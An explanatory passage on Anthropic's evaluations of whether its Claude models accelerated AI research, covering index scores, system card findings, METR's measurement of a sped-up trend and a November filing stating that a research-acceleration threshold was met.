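The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, provided some evidence that Mythos Preview had been an exception. In the statement quoted on LessWrong, Anthropic placed Opus 4.7 about 1 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. The commenter concluded from this that Mythos Preview had probably not sped up Anthropic's research much, but the evidence is weak because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so didn't count as a new record in the slope calculation.

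In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and did not cross the threshold for acceleration. *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's system card, puts it at 162.1 on Anthropic's index, compared with 161 for Claude Fable 5. At the trend before Mythos Preview, that difference is about a month of progress. The review also criticises the autonomy tests, which are now too easy to show differences between models.

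Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) rates the risk from automated AI research as low. It describes the new model as well below Anthropic's human researchers and its effect on the pace of research as "in line with current trends". It also reports that METR's tests produced consistent findings. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

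Being "in line with current trends" is reassuring only if the trend has not sped up. METR later found that the trend had sped up by a factor of about 1.9 since October 2025. In November, Anthropic declared in the filing Zinner describes that the threshold had been met.

A measured rate of 1.9 is slightly below double, and the definition in version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest sustained pace seen without significant help from AI. But that definition covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, as the 2025 version covered projected growth. The filing relied partly on such expectations.
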